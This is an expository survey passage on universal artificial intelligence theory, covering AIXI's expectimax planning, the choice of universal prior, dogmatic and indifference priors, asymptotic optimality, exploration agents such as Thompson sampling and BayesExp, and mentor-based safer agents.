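- **The alternating maxima and sums** are expectimax, running to the end of the agent's life.
- **arg max** returns the best action itself and not its value. If several actions tie, the agent may take any of them.

The formula contains no posterior weights because it leaves out the step in Bayes' rule that divides by the probability of the past. That probability is the same for every action the agent is now considering, so dividing by it would not change which action is best.

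It also contains no randomness, since each program determines its percepts completely. A lever that pays at random is equivalent to a weighted collection of programs, each with its own fixed sequence of payouts. Veness and colleagues give an equivalent version that sums over probabilistic environments ρ with weights 2^(−K(ρ)), the form of mixture used in the belief update.

### Beliefs as states

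The expectimax formula uses ξ(e | h, a), the mixture's prediction after the history h. Deeper in the tree, h includes imagined percepts, so the prediction uses the weights the agent would have after seeing them. The agent's plans therefore account for its future learning. For this reason, the planning software by Veness and colleagues has to update the history during the search to reflect what the agent would know by then.

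The agent plans with a mixture whose state is the whole history, which never repeats, although the agent's beliefs can. If every candidate is an MDP, the visible state and the posterior weights together contain everything that matters for the future. Researchers call this pair a *hyperstate* and the resulting decision process a *Bayes-adaptive MDP*. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits this formulation to work by Duff in 2002. The Bayes-adaptive MDP is known, and its optimal policy is the Bayes-optimal policy for the unknown MDP.

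With the safe and unknown levers, the agent can hold only three beliefs, in which the probability that the unknown lever gives a reward is 0.4, 1 or 0. The reduction from histories to beliefs is much larger in the earlier example with environments A, B and C, where ten pulls can produce more than a million histories (4¹⁰) but only 11 different beliefs. In each of these environments, a success on the left has the same probability as a failure on the right, so the agent only needs to count the total number of these two results.

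The hyperstate also explains behaviour that looks inconsistent. An agent may pull the unknown lever on Monday and the safe one on Tuesday, although the machine is the same, because its belief has changed. The optimal policy always prescribes the same action for the same hyperstate (and, if the agent's lifetime is finite, the same number of remaining steps). *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) notes that one can therefore compute the policy by working backwards through the hyperstates. But the number of hyperstates usually grows exponentially with the planning horizon, as *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out, so this method is practical only for small problems.

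### The size of the tree

If no histories can be merged, the agent has to consider them all. With A actions, E percepts and a horizon of m steps, the full tree has (A · E)ᵐ leaves. With two actions and two percepts, the tree has about a million leaves at ten steps and about a trillion at twenty.

Looking only a few steps ahead does not always work. In Hutter's example, a chess-playing agent receives a reward only when it wins a game, so an agent that maximises its next reward plays very badly. Discounting lets the agent cut the tree off at some step. Leike proves that, with rewards between 0 and 1, ignoring everything after a given step changes a policy's value by at most the share of the discount weight that lies beyond that step. But even with two actions and two percepts, a tree that covers 95 per cent of the discount weight at γ = 0.99 has about 10¹⁸⁰ leaves.

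Practical agents examine only a sample of the tree. Kim and Lee propose a different kind of universal agent, AIQI, which applies induction directly to the returns that follow its actions, without modelling the environment. It is the first agent of this kind proven to eventually act nearly optimally, provided its candidates include the truth.

### Why not plan for the most probable environment?

An agent that acts as if the environment with the highest posterior weight were the true one can earn less than the Bayes-optimal agent. With the two levers, the more probable environment is the one in which the unknown lever never pays, so this agent always pulls the safe lever. With a thousand steps left, it earns 500. The Bayes-optimal agent tries the unknown lever once and expects 0.4 · 1,000 + 0.6 · 999 · 0.5 = 699.7.

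The shortcut can also make an agent reckless. Suppose one step is left, the safe lever always gives a reward of 0.9, and the unknown lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. An agent that trusts the most probable environment pulls the unknown lever, for an expected reward of 0.6 instead of a certain 0.9.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) proves that a Bayes-optimal policy may take actions that are suboptimal in every environment the agent considers possible. In the earlier example, one of two unmarked doors gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives nothing. Suppose the agent can also spend one step looking through a window to see which door gives the reward. An agent that already knew the right door would never use the window. But an agent that considers the doors equally likely and has ten steps left expects a total reward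 of 5 if it chooses at once and 9 if it looks first.

They also show the effect in an experiment. An agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture and lost a point for each wrong guess until it guessed correctly. A standard algorithm, which treated the task as a known MDP, learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so when it was wrong about a new picture, it kept repeating the same answer. A version that ruled out each label it had guessed incorrectly did better on new pictures, although the two performed equally well in training.

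A related shortcut is to plan for the simplest environment that the percepts have not yet ruled out. Aslanides explains that this fails in random environments, where the percepts may never rule out a false candidate. In a maze without randomness, the shortcut had an advantage over a Bayesian agent when the true layout was among the simplest. The Bayesian agent gave every layout the same prior weight, which Aslanides notes was too much for the complicated ones.

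## Where do the prior weights come from, and how much do they matter?

The prior weights used so far were arbitrary, including the 0.4 probability that the unknown lever pays. AIXI takes its weights from the universal prior, which derives them from the lengths of programs on a universal machine, so they depend on which of infinitely many such machines is chosen. A bad choice does little harm to a forecaster that only observes, but the choice can determine how an acting agent behaves for its entire lifetime.

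### Two forms of the universal prior

The direct way to define the universal prior is to list all the environments in AIXI's class and give each environment ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that prints ν's number in the list. No valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1.

The other definition uses coin tosses. It runs programs on a universal machine U, called a *monotone* machine, that reads its program bit by bit, reads the agent's actions as they come, and can add to its output but never erase it. If a fair coin toss determines each bit of the program, the mixture's probability for a sequence of percepts is the chance that U prints them. This is the same sum over programs as in the one-line formula for AIXI, with each program counted only up to the last bit needed to print the percepts.

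A particular short program comes up more often than a particular long one, so short programs get more prior weight without anyone adding a preference for them.

The two forms are closely related. If a c-bit code makes U imitate machine i, a random string begins with that code with probability 2^(−c), and machine i then uses the remaining bits as its own random input. The coin tosses therefore pick an environment and then run it, as in the lottery picture of a mixture. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that every environment of the kind AIXI considers arises from some machine with random input, up to a bounded factor.

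The two forms are equivalent but not necessarily equal, so they may still give different numbers on a single machine (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*). However, Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, summarises a proof by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter that the random-bit priors of all universal machines form the same set as the mixtures whose positive weights a program can approximate from below. Choosing a machine is therefore equivalent to choosing the weights.

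A universal machine must be able to imitate every other machine, not just print every output. Young gives the example of a machine that copies its input. It can print anything, but it gives a run of n zeros a probability of only 2^(−n), while a machine that prints only zeros gives that run probability 1. The ratio between these probabilities is 2^n, which no constant bounds for all n, so the copying machine lacks dominance.

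### Programs that fall silent

Some programs print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than the probability of the history so far. A probability assignment that allows for this is called a *semimeasure*. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a source that produces nothing with probability 1/2 and otherwise tosses a fair coin forever. Its first bit is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, and the remaining 1/2 is the probability that there is no first bit.

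The class includes such programs because no algorithm can identify them all. Sterkenburg gives a related reason for including them. The mixture of all computable probability measures is not computable, by a diagonal argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, so it does not belong to the class it mixes. The larger class of semimeasures that programs can approximate from below does contain its own universal mixtures.

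An agent that maximises reward has to put some value on the missing probability. The usual interpretation treats it as the chance that the agent dies and collects no more reward. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that programs tend to stop producing output when the agent dies, and they propose treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. The semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations. They value a policy by the *Choquet integral*, which in this case equals the policy's lowest expected reward across the distributions in the set.

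If rewards are never negative and can be zero, both readings give the same value, because the worst possible continuation is zero reward forever. They give different values in an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call perilous. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is an even chance that no percept arrives then or later. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, and a reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). If the missing percepts mean death, always taking action 1 has value 1 and always taking action 2 has value 2/3. If they mean ignorance, the worst possible continuation is a reward of 1 at every step, so always taking action 2 has value 4/3 and the agent prefers it.

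Neither reading is fully convincing. Sterkenburg objects to the first reading because, if the world can end, one could encode the end as an ordinary symbol in the sequence. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. Solomonoff's remedy was to rescale the predictions at each step so that they add to 1.

### The case for the universal prior

Genewein and colleagues argue that the universal prior is not arbitrary, because first principles of algorithmic information theory motivate it. Its main attraction is that it gives every computable environment a positive weight.

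In 2011, Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter argued that the universal prior also resolves old puzzles about induction, including the confirmation problem (abstract in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025). Suppose a forecaster spreads her belief evenly over all possible proportions of black ravens. The hypothesis that every raven is black then has weight zero, and no number of black ravens can raise it. Under the universal prior, this hypothesis has positive weight from the start, since a short program can print "black" forever.

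The obvious worry is that program length depends on the programming language. The *invariance theorem* is the standard answer. If a universal machine U needs a translator of c bits to run programs written for another universal machine V, then for every environment ν,

K_U(ν) ≤ K_V(ν) + c

and the same holds with U and V exchanged, possibly with a different constant. A similar result holds for the mixtures. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives it as an inequality in which the probability of any string on one machine lies between two fixed multiples of its probability on the other.

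The total squared prediction error is at most K(μ) · ln 2, where μ is the true environment. A 100-bit translator between machines raises this limit by at most 100 · ln 2, or about 69, over an infinite lifetime. According to *Realism about the external world*, theorists therefore regard the choice of machine as largely unimportant and prove only theorems that hold for every machine.

### Does the prior justify Occam's razor?

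Sterkenburg, of the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, disputes much of this, beginning with the word "universal". Calling the mixture universal assumes that the world is computable, which is a broad assumption but a hard one to evaluate. A defender might instead argue that people can use only computable predictors, whatever nature is like, and that the mixture does nearly as well as the best of them. But the mixture is not computable, so people cannot use it. They can use a computable approximation, but any such approximation must fail on some computable sequence, so it lacks the one property that made the mixture worth approximating.

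The invariance theorem also applies only to two machines chosen in advance, while the data may grow without limit. Sterkenburg points out that if the data come first, someone can choose two universal machines whose probabilities for those data differ by any factor. For example, a universal machine might print the complete works of Shakespeare if its input starts with 1, and run the rest of the input as an ordinary program if it starts with 0. The complete works would then be among the simplest texts for that machine.

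Sterkenburg argues that the proofs do not depend on Occam's razor, the preference for simplicity. The mixture learns because of dominance, which requires only that every weight be positive. The same family of mixtures arises when the program bits come from a biased coin, even though a program's probability then no longer depends on its length alone. Every predictor also corresponds to some code that gives short descriptions to the data to which it assigns high probability, so every predictor favours simplicity in some sense.

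Simplicity still matters to the error bounds, which are lower for environments with a high prior weight. No prior can give every environment a high weight, since at most a thousand can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. There are infinitely many long programs and only a limited number of short ones, so every prior must give very little weight to nearly all complicated environments. A preference for simplicity in this weak sense is unavoidable, but it does not determine how to rank any particular handful of environments, which is what a forecaster with limited data needs to know.

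Defenders have two replies. *Realism about the external world* counts as predictions of such a theory only those that hold on every universal machine, so the theory predicts little about a short run of data. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. To address this, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. Sterkenburg holds that any usable method has an inductive bias, whatever its origin, and that researchers should study which kinds of data suit that bias. These two recommendations are compatible in practice.

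### The indifference prior

Unlike a forecaster, an agent with a bad prior may never take the action that would correct that prior. Leike and Hutter use this difference to show that AIXI cannot have an invariance theorem.

The *indifference prior* applies to an agent that lives for m steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. It uses a machine U′, built from an ordinary universal machine U, that treats the first m bits of its program as a scrambling key. U′ swaps the agent's action for the other one at each step where the key has a 1, and leaves it unchanged where the key has a 0. The rest of the program then runs on U with the scrambled actions. U′ is still universal, because a key of m zeros leaves every action unchanged.

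In the random-bit form of the prior, the key consists of fair coin tosses. Whichever action the agent chooses, the program receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently at every step. The percepts therefore have the same distribution under every policy, so all policies have the same expected reward and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Suppose a program describes a left lever that always gives a reward and a right lever that never does. U′ has equally long programs for every pattern of swapping the levers from step to step. If the agent pulls the left lever at step 1 and gets a reward, it can infer that the key didn't swap the levers at step 1, but it learns nothing about step 2.

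Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural. Its shortest program is longer than m bits, and the result no longer holds if the agent lives longer than m steps, so a constant is small only relative to the agent's lifetime. Prediction has a similar weakness. If the shortest program for a sequence has more than m bits, the theory does not guarantee fewer than m wrong guesses in the first m steps.

### The dogmatic prior

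The *dogmatic prior* doesn't require a fixed lifetime and needs very few bits. It can be built around any computable policy π. Each environment ν gets a punishing copy, which gives the same percepts as ν while the agent follows π, but zero reward forever once the agent deviates. Because π is computable, the copies also belong to AIXI's class. The version of the proof in Leike's thesis gives the original prior a small share ε of the total weight and divides the remaining 1 − ε among the punishing copies, in proportion to the weights of their originals. Every environment still has a positive weight, so the result is a universal prior.

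While the agent follows π, an environment and its copy give every percept the same probability, so the evidence never changes the relative weights of the original mixture and the mixture of copies. If the agent deviates, the copies contribute nothing and the originals at most 1, so the value of deviating is at most ε. Continuing with π has the same expected value as it does under the original mixture, and whenever that value exceeds ε, following π is the only optimal choice.

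Let ε be 0.01, and let π be the commuter's policy of always taking the bus. The bus is on time half the time, and the train is always on time. Once she has learned how often the bus is on time, she values staying with it at about 0.5 and switching to the train at no more than 0.01, so she takes the bus for the rest of her life. A single punctual train ride would refute every punishing copy, since they all give that outcome probability zero, but she never takes the train. She might try it only if she came to expect fewer than about one bus in a hundred to be on time.

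This takes only a small change of machine. Leike and Hutter calculate that an ordinary program needs at most log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, to run on the dogmatic machine, which is seven bits for ε = 0.01. The limit on the commuter's total squared prediction error rises by ln 100, or about 4.6. Her predictions about the bus stay within that limit, but she loses half a unit of reward every day.

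Leike and Hutter show that the same trick can keep AIXI on any bandit arm with a nonzero expected reward. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the trick can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. Other Bayesian agents have the same problem if the designer can reweight their priors freely. The problem arises because the agents explore too little, but to explore more, they must take actions they consider dangerous.

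Leike also constructs a prior against AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI that follows only programs whose estimates of their own value it can prove to be sound. Before running any program, the machine that defines this prior searches for a contradiction in arithmetic for a limited number of steps, and it would output an impossibly high estimate if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search always fails and the machine works like an ordinary one. But Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl cannot prove that any program's estimates are sound and has no program to follow.

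### A measure of intelligence that depends on the machine

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a number, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

Here w is the universal prior and V(π, ν) is the policy's value in ν from the first step. The sum is the policy's value in the mixture, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if AIXI and the test use the same machine.

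If the machines differ, the ranking can reverse. Leike and Hutter prove that, on any such test, some version of AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. This version has the dogmatic prior for a computable policy that scores very badly. One can also keep AIXI fixed and choose a test on which it does badly. For example, an environment could give zero reward forever if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and a reward of 1 forever if it starts with any other. If this environment has 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01 and every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Every computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine.

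Even on a fixed machine, an agent can get a high score by looking up its responses in a table. With γ = 0.9, the first 29 steps account for 95 per cent of the discount weight, so an agent that uses a table of AIXI's responses for those steps scores within 0.05 of AIXI, whatever the agent does afterwards. The table is finite, so a program that looks up answers in it is computable, although nobody could compile the table.

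Genewein and colleagues still present the score as a formal definition of machine intelligence, with AIXI as its upper bound. This is correct for any given reference machine. But Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because the score depends on a weighting that the theory does not supply. In 2013, Legg and Joel Veness proposed a symmetric prior under which random behaviour scores exactly 1/2, but this fixes only one point on the scale.

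### Is there a natural machine?

The dependence would matter less if one universal machine were clearly the right one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by looking at how easily they simulate one another. He used a random walk among machines in which a step to another machine is more probable if the program needed to simulate it is short. As Leike and Hutter report, the walk has no stable long-run distribution, so it cannot give each machine an objective weight.

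A simpler proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a reference machine. This rules out the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, because one of its translators needs m bits. It does much less to exclude the dogmatic prior, because one of its translators needs only seven bits and the other needs little more than a description of U and the policy, which can be as short as "always take the bus". Someone also has to choose the reference machine, which raises the original question again.

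Averaging over all the universal machines does not avoid the choice either, because the designer must then choose how to weight them. Young adds this second layer of weights and proves that the resulting mixtures are exactly the ordinary universal mixtures. The second layer is still useful because it can learn from a whole dataset. Each sequence shifts weight towards the machines that made it probable, and the average excess error, compared with the true source of the data, falls to zero as the dataset grows.

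Training on data, as Genewein and colleagues suggest, is the most practical of these options, and it could even correct the commuter's beliefs. If she accepted records of other people's punctual train journeys as evidence about her own environment, they would rule out the punishing copies, but not a copy in which the punishment begins tomorrow, since that copy fits every record so far. Describing it takes some extra bits, and the number depends on the machine.

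## Does the agent learn to act well?

The agent does not always learn to act well. If the true environment is in its class, a Bayes-optimal agent eventually predicts the results of its own policy correctly, including how much reward the policy will bring. It is also Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy once the class contains all computable environments. However, the agent may never find the best policy, and in a class that large, there is always some environment in which it keeps earning less reward than it could. Researchers have designed agents that avoid this failure by exploring more, but in environments where mistakes can be fatal, the extra exploration eventually destroys or disables them.

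### Knowing what its own policy is worth

When the mixture's predictions merge with the truth, so do its values. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so Leike can bound the difference between a policy's values in two environments by the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event. For any policy π and any true environment μ in the class, with probability one,

V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0

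as the history h grows, provided that the agent follows π. This covers the Bayes-optimal policy too. An agent that goes on expecting 0.8 from its policy must in the long run be getting about 0.8.

The result does not compare the agent's policy with any other. In the earlier example with environment D, the agent estimated the left lever's value correctly but never learned that the right lever was better.

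### Pareto optimality

A policy is *Pareto optimal* in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that the Bayes-optimal policy has this property. Every environment has positive weight in the mixture, so a policy that did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher value in the mixture than the Bayes-optimal policy. This is impossible because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest value in the mixture by definition.

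Hutter also bounded how much a rival policy can gain in one environment by accepting a loss in another. If the rival does worse than the agent in only one environment λ, by an amount d, it can do better in another environment η by at most d · w(λ) / w(η). This bound is strong when η has a high weight. But if η has a thousandth of λ's weight, a loss of 0.001 in λ could allow a gain of 1 in η, the largest possible. The bound therefore depends on the prior, as the intelligence score Υ does.

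Plain Pareto optimality does not depend on the prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy satisfies it in the class of all computable environments. A policy π is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better in some environment and at least as well in all the others. Any policy that does better than π somewhere must choose a different action from π after some history. One of the computable environments reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The other policy does worse than π in that environment, so it does not dominate π. By the same argument, even a policy that always does nothing is Pareto optimal.

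### Comparing the agent with the best policy

A more useful standard is the gap between the agent's value and the highest value that any policy could achieve in the true environment from the same point on:

V*(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h)

A policy is *asymptotically optimal* if this gap goes to zero in every environment of the class. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes two versions. *Strong* asymptotic optimality requires the gap itself to go to zero, while *weak* asymptotic optimality requires only that its average over time go to zero. Leike adds a version *in mean*, which requires the expected gap at step t to go to zero as t grows.

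Suppose one lever always gives a reward, the other never does, and an agent pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It wastes only 20 of its first million pulls, so it is weakly optimal here. But at γ = 0.9 the gap is at least 0.1 at each of those steps, so it doesn't converge to zero and the agent is not strongly optimal.

All these standards are lenient about traps because they compare policies only "from the same point on". Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that has entered a trap it can't leave counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

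### Good enough

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010, and his proof applies to every Bayes-optimal agent whose class includes all computable environments.

A machine with two levers illustrates Leike's version of the proof. The safe lever gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull. The other lever gives nothing and jams the machine. If the agent pulls it at step t, the jam lasts until only a fraction 1/t of the discount weight remains. At γ = 0.9, a pull at step 100 jams the machine for 44 steps, and a pull at step 1,000 jams it for 66.

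Suppose the agent pulled the jamming lever infinitely often. Just before each pull, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t, which goes to zero. Since the agent learns the value of its own policy, its estimate before each pull would go to zero too. But this environment is deterministic and the percepts never contradict it, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w. The safe lever is worth 0.5 in this environment, so the best policy in the mixture always has a value of at least w/2 there. The agent follows that policy, so its estimate cannot go to zero. It therefore pulls the jamming lever only finitely often.

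Suppose a second environment is identical up to that point, but from then on the neglected lever gives a reward of 1 on every pull. The agent sees the same percepts as before, so it never pulls that lever again and gets 0.5 per step forever instead of 1. Orseau calls this the *good enough effect*.

A badly chosen prior, such as the dogmatic prior, can stop an agent from exploring. Orseau's result is more general because it holds for every choice of positive weights. The prior only affects when the agent stops exploring, and therefore which environments it fails in.

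### Could any other agent do better?

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether the problem came from Bayesian agents or from the class of environments. They proved that, if the discount scheme is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable deterministic environments.

The proof uses an agent with two actions, up and down. Up gives a reward of 0.5 and down gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop going down for long runs, because each one opens a sizeable gap from the optimal value. At γ = 0.9, a run of three is already too long, so after some step T the policy never goes down three times in a row. A second environment is identical until T, but from then on the third consecutive down gives a reward of 1, as does every down after it. Going down forever from T is worth 0.81. The policy never reaches this reward, so it gets at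 most 0.5.

Leike stresses that the theorem covers only deterministic policies. In this example, a policy could go down with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, independently each time. The expected loss from doing so goes to zero. But the chance of going down three times in a row around step t is about 1/t, and these chances add up to infinity, so with probability one the agent eventually discovers the reward.

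Lattimore and Hutter also showed that a computable deterministic policy cannot even be weakly optimal. If a program can compute the policy, another program can compute an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy takes. This argument does not apply to uncomputable policies. For geometric discounting, they constructed a weakly optimal one by adding bursts of exploration to an agent similar to AIXI.

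Even uncomputable deterministic policies fail if the agent looks too far ahead. Under discount weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the remaining weight at step 1,000 lies beyond step 2,000. To explore properly, the agent needs a number of steps comparable to its whole past, and that much exploration keeps its average performance below optimal.

### When the Bayes-optimal agent succeeds

These failures come from enormous classes of environments. For smaller classes, Hutter proved the *self-optimizing theorem* in a 2002 paper. If a single policy succeeds in every environment in the class, the Bayes-optimal policy does too.

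Call the gap between a policy's value in an environment and the best achievable value there its *loss*. For the Bayes-optimal policy and any other policy π,

w(μ) · loss of Bayes in μ ≤ Σ w(ν) · loss of Bayes in ν ≤ Σ w(ν) · loss of π in ν

The first step holds because losses are never negative, and the second because the policy with the highest average value has the lowest average loss. If π loses at most 0.01 in every environment and μ has weight 1/4, the Bayes-optimal policy loses at most 0.04 in μ. With a weight of 2⁻²⁰, π's loss would have to be below one in a million for the bound to be informative. In the simplest version of the theorem, the agent has a fixed lifetime of m steps, and its average reward approaches the optimum as m increases.

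Ergodic MDPs satisfy the condition. Hutter uses the term in a weak sense, requiring only that some policy visit every state infinitely often. One policy that succeeds in all such MDPs acts at random for about the first m^(2/3) steps of an m-step lifetime, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the best policy for its estimates. With a lifetime of a million steps, it explores for 10,000, or one per cent. Its estimates are then off by roughly one over the square root of 10,000, which is also one per cent. The fraction of time spent exploring and the estimation error both shrink like m^(−1/3), up to a constant that depends on the MDP.

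The two unmarked doors do not satisfy the theorem's premise, so the theorem gives no guarantee for such a class. Any policy that opens a door has a loss of at least one half in one of the two environments, and waiting longer never reduces that loss.

The theorem must be stated more carefully when rewards are discounted, and Leike attributes a good deal of confusion to an inexplicit statement of it. The theorem requires policies that do well after the history that the Bayes-optimal agent itself produces. A policy that would have explored thoroughly from the first step does not help an agent that has already spent a thousand steps on one lever. In an ergodic MDP, a policy can ignore the history and explore from scratch, but the lost reward is negligible only if the agent's horizon keeps growing. Geometric discounting, the usual choice, has a constant horizon, so it fails this condition.

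Suppose an agent choosing between the safe and unknown levers gives the unknown lever a 5 per cent chance of always paying 1. At γ = 0.9, the agent never tries the unknown lever, because this chance is below the threshold of 1/11. If the reward at step k has weight 1/k² instead, the agent grows more patient with age and first tries the lever at step 37.

Leike connects asymptotic optimality with *regret*, the total reward lost compared with following the best policy from the first step. Unlike asymptotic optimality, regret includes the reward an agent loses by falling into a trap. An environment is *recoverable* if the value lost by switching to the optimal policy late, even after the worst possible start, shrinks toward zero as the switch happens later. In a recoverable environment, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has regret that grows more slowly than time, provided the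 discount scheme is well-behaved and its horizon grows more slowly than time.

### Agents that explore more

To be asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, an agent has to keep exploring forever, and each time for an entire horizon. Otherwise it might miss a reward at the end of a long corridor that opened only recently. Occasional random actions are not enough. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give the example of an agent that acts at random with probability 1/t at step t, which may never learn about something observable only at exponentially growing intervals.

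*Thompson sampling*, a bandit method from 1933 that also works in finite MDPs, explores by random sampling. The agent draws an environment with probability equal to its posterior weight, follows that environment's optimal policy for one horizon, and then draws again. If the agent has a 5 per cent belief that the unknown lever is better, it tries that lever after about 20 draws on average, whatever the value of γ.

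If the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, the lower rewards it receives reduce that environment's weight. An environment that predicts too little reward may keep its weight while the agent follows the policy for that environment. But the agent will sometimes draw a better environment, and receiving more reward than the first one predicted then reduces the first one's weight. Leike offers this as intuition and proves the theorem for random environments by other means.

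Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward while it learns. In one of Leike's examples, the first arm of a bandit gives slightly less than 1, one unknown arm among n gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. If n is 100 and the first arm gives 0.99, an agent that drops each bad arm after one pull still tries about 50 bad arms before finding the good one. It then needs about 5,000 steps to make up the lost reward. The Bayes-optimal agent at γ = 0.9 stays with the first arm.

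An *information-seeking* agent ignores reward and maximises expected information gain, which is the expected drop in its uncertainty about which environment it is in. Unlike agents that seek unpredictable percepts, it isn't distracted by noise, because noise does not help to tell environments apart. It learns the value of actions it does not take, which reward-seeking agents generally fail to do. Leike observes that the agent cannot tell when to switch from seeking information to seeking reward, because it would have to know the true environment to check whether it had learned enough.

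*BayesExp*, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, seeks information for a whole horizon whenever the expected information gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal step. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, so these exploration periods become rarer.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) showed that strong optimality is possible for computable probabilistic environments, which had been an open question. Its agent, Inq, explores at random and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem does not apply to Inq because of this randomness.

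| Agent | Guarantee if the true environment is in the class | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | The gap vanishes | Some policies must succeed throughout the class after the agent's own histories |
| Thompson sampling | The expected gap vanishes | None on the discounting |
| Information-seeking | Predictions become correct even for policies the agent does not follow | No guarantee about reward |
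| BayesExp | The average gap over time vanishes | The horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Inq | The gap itself vanishes | The horizon stays bounded |

The table lists what Leike proved about Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues also call Thompson sampling weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike's thesis leaves open whether it is.

None of these guarantees limits how long the agent may take to start acting well. An agent could act badly for its first billion steps and still be asymptotically optimal. Leike nevertheless considers asymptotic optimality the only standard for the general problem that is achievable, rules out some policies, and does not depend on a prior.

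### The price of trying everything

Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that an asymptotically optimal agent in a dangerous world ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability one. They assume that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no way to get near-maximal reward forever, because an agent in heaven would have no reason to keep exploring. For the asymptotically optimal agents already known, the conclusion holds even without this assumption.

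For any event, such as the destruction of the agent, some computable environment agrees with everything the agent has seen but gives a large reward for the actions that lead to that event. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must keep trying those actions for as long as they are available. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand attempts is at most about 1 in 23,000. It can avoid destruction only if it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to bring it about. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent that acts in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself, just as an autopilot flying a plane is able to crash it.

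Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming ergodicity. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption is more dangerous than most simplifications, because an algorithm designed for a world without fatal mistakes may make a fatal mistake in the real world. By comparison, an algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse on real noise.

The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. Whether AIXI stops exploring before it reaches the cliff depends on its prior, and some priors can lead it over the edge.

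Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. In a simple environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents they tested.

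### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops the idea further with an agent that relies on one or more trusted mentors to avoid fatal mistakes, so it does not need to recover from them. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes environments that can also give a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of high rewards, the agent therefore expects little benefit from trying something new and sees a risk of a much larger loss.

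The agent normally follows its Bayes-optimal policy. If the value of that policy in the mixture falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over until the value recovers. A mentor also takes over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for a stretch whose length grows with the logarithm of t. These random stretches are the agent's only deliberate exploration.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret is sublinear. They count the steps at which the agent's value is at least ε below that of the best mentor, leaving out mentors it almost never consults. For any ε above zero, this count grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), where T is the total number of steps. Because the comparison is with the best mentor and not the best possible policy, the agent may overlook a better lever if every mentor does.

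The agent also keeps handing control to its mentors for a long time. Ebtekar and Cohen's formulas imply that, at γ = 0.9, random handovers still take up nearly a fifth of the agent's time after a million steps and about 3 per cent after a billion.

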